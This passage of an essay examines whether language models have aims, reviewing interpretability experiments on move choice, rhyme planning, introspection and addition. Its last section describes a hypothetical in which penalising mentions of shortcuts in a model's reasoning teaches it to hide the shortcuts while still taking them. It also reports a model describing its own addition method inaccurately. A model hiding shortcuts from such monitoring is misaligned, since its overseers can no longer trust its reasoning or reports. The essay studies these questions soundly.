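|---|---|
| Added a sentence, eventual move below 70% likely | 100% |
| Added a sentence, eventual move at least 95% likely | 62.5% |
| Pushed activations towards a move | 3.6% |
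| Pushed activations in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replaced all activations for the last 12 tokens or fewer | 20.8% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6 percent of the time. When reasoning was copied from a decision about a different position, the model also tended to prefer the move from that decision. The written reasoning therefore helps to determine the move, even though the model often settles on one long before the text states it. The failed edits don't show that the activations play no part in choosing the move, since the researchers may have edited them incorrectly.

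The experiment doesn't show that the model had no aim. A traveller who believes bad directions takes the wrong road, but she is still trying to reach the same town. To test the model's aim, we would need to move the goal to another square and see whether its route changed to match, but Okcu and colleagues kept the layout fixed. They also gave the model no record of its earlier moves, so any aim that lasted from one step to the next had to come from the prompt each time. The experiment is better evidence about how the model selects means, and it shows that the model can have the information it needs and fail to use it. Okcu and colleagues say that their talk of beliefs and preferences is not evidence of intentionality.

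### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a state more like an aim in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

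When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". They inserted planned words in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. They found such patterns in only about half the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

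The planned word guides the model's choice of means, because the model picks earlier words that lead up to it, and changing the plan changes the line. The planned word is also the model's own in a way that the goal in the Smallville file is not, because neither the user who asked for a rhyme nor the developers who trained the model to write well chose "rabbit".

However, this aim is short-lived. The patterns were active only at the line break, and interfering with them elsewhere had no effect. They can still guide the rest of the line because a model can draw on activations from earlier in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, shows that models can also keep a topic active while writing about something else. Claude Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying an unrelated sentence than when told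 not to think about them, though the strength varied a good deal from word to word.

The rhyme experiments did not test whether the model treats departures from its plan as errors. If someone inserted a few words that led away from "rabbit", a model that was really aiming for that word should try to steer the line back to it. If the model instead carried on with whatever now sounded natural, its plan would be more like a dart player's preparation, which shapes the throw but can't correct the dart's path after release.

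### Words the model did not mean

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing this standard. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

Next, Lindsey added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in its answer. The model then disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding a pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the answer, did not have this effect. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words.

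So the model was comparing the word with something in its earlier activations, not only with the visible text, and when he changed those activations, he changed what counted as a mistake. We would expect this if the model had a short-lived intention to say a particular word, but the experiment can't fully exclude the possibility that it worked out afresh which word the altered sentence suggested. The model also gave a verdict only when asked and did not correct anything. We could combine the two experiments by changing a planned rhyme, inserting words that spoil it, and seeing which rhyme the model tries to restore.

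This kind of judgement resembles the knowledge Anscombe thought people have of their intentional actions, because it does not come from reading one's own output. But it is unreliable. In a further experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey requires that a model's report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that this dependence not run through the model's own output. Llama-3.3-70B would not meet the last requirement, because it can tell from its text that it has gone off topic.

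*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that yes-or-no questions confound this design. Interference might simply make a model more inclined to answer yes. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the injections did not make the model answer yes more often. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. They attribute the ability mainly to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own states, but an agent that notices one disturbance in five could not rely on that access to guide its actions.

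### How models describe their own work

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of patterns produced an estimate near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

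Like Billy, the model does something correctly but describes it wrongly, probably because it learned to add and to explain addition from different features of its training. But this is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of what it is doing. Anscombe required people to know that they are sawing a plank, not how their brains move the saw. The model was wrong about its internal process but right that it was adding 36 and 59. The mistake also doesn't count against its having an aim, since both sets of patterns help it get the sum right.

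A missing explanation of what a model is doing could be more misleading than a wrong one. Suppose developers want a model to take fewer shortcuts but penalise it only when its written reasoning mentions one. Training might then teach the model to mention shortcuts less while taking as many as before.

Anyone who judged this model's aims by its reasoning would think that it had become more honest in its work, even though it still took shortcuts. The model may have been hiding them, which would require an aim of avoiding the penalty and some grasp of what triggered it. Or training may have simply weakened its habit of writing about shortcuts without changing its habit of taking them. Researchers could test this by convincing the model that nobody will penalise its reasoning in a particular task. It should start mentioning shortcuts again if it was hiding them, but not if it had lost the habit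 of writing about them.
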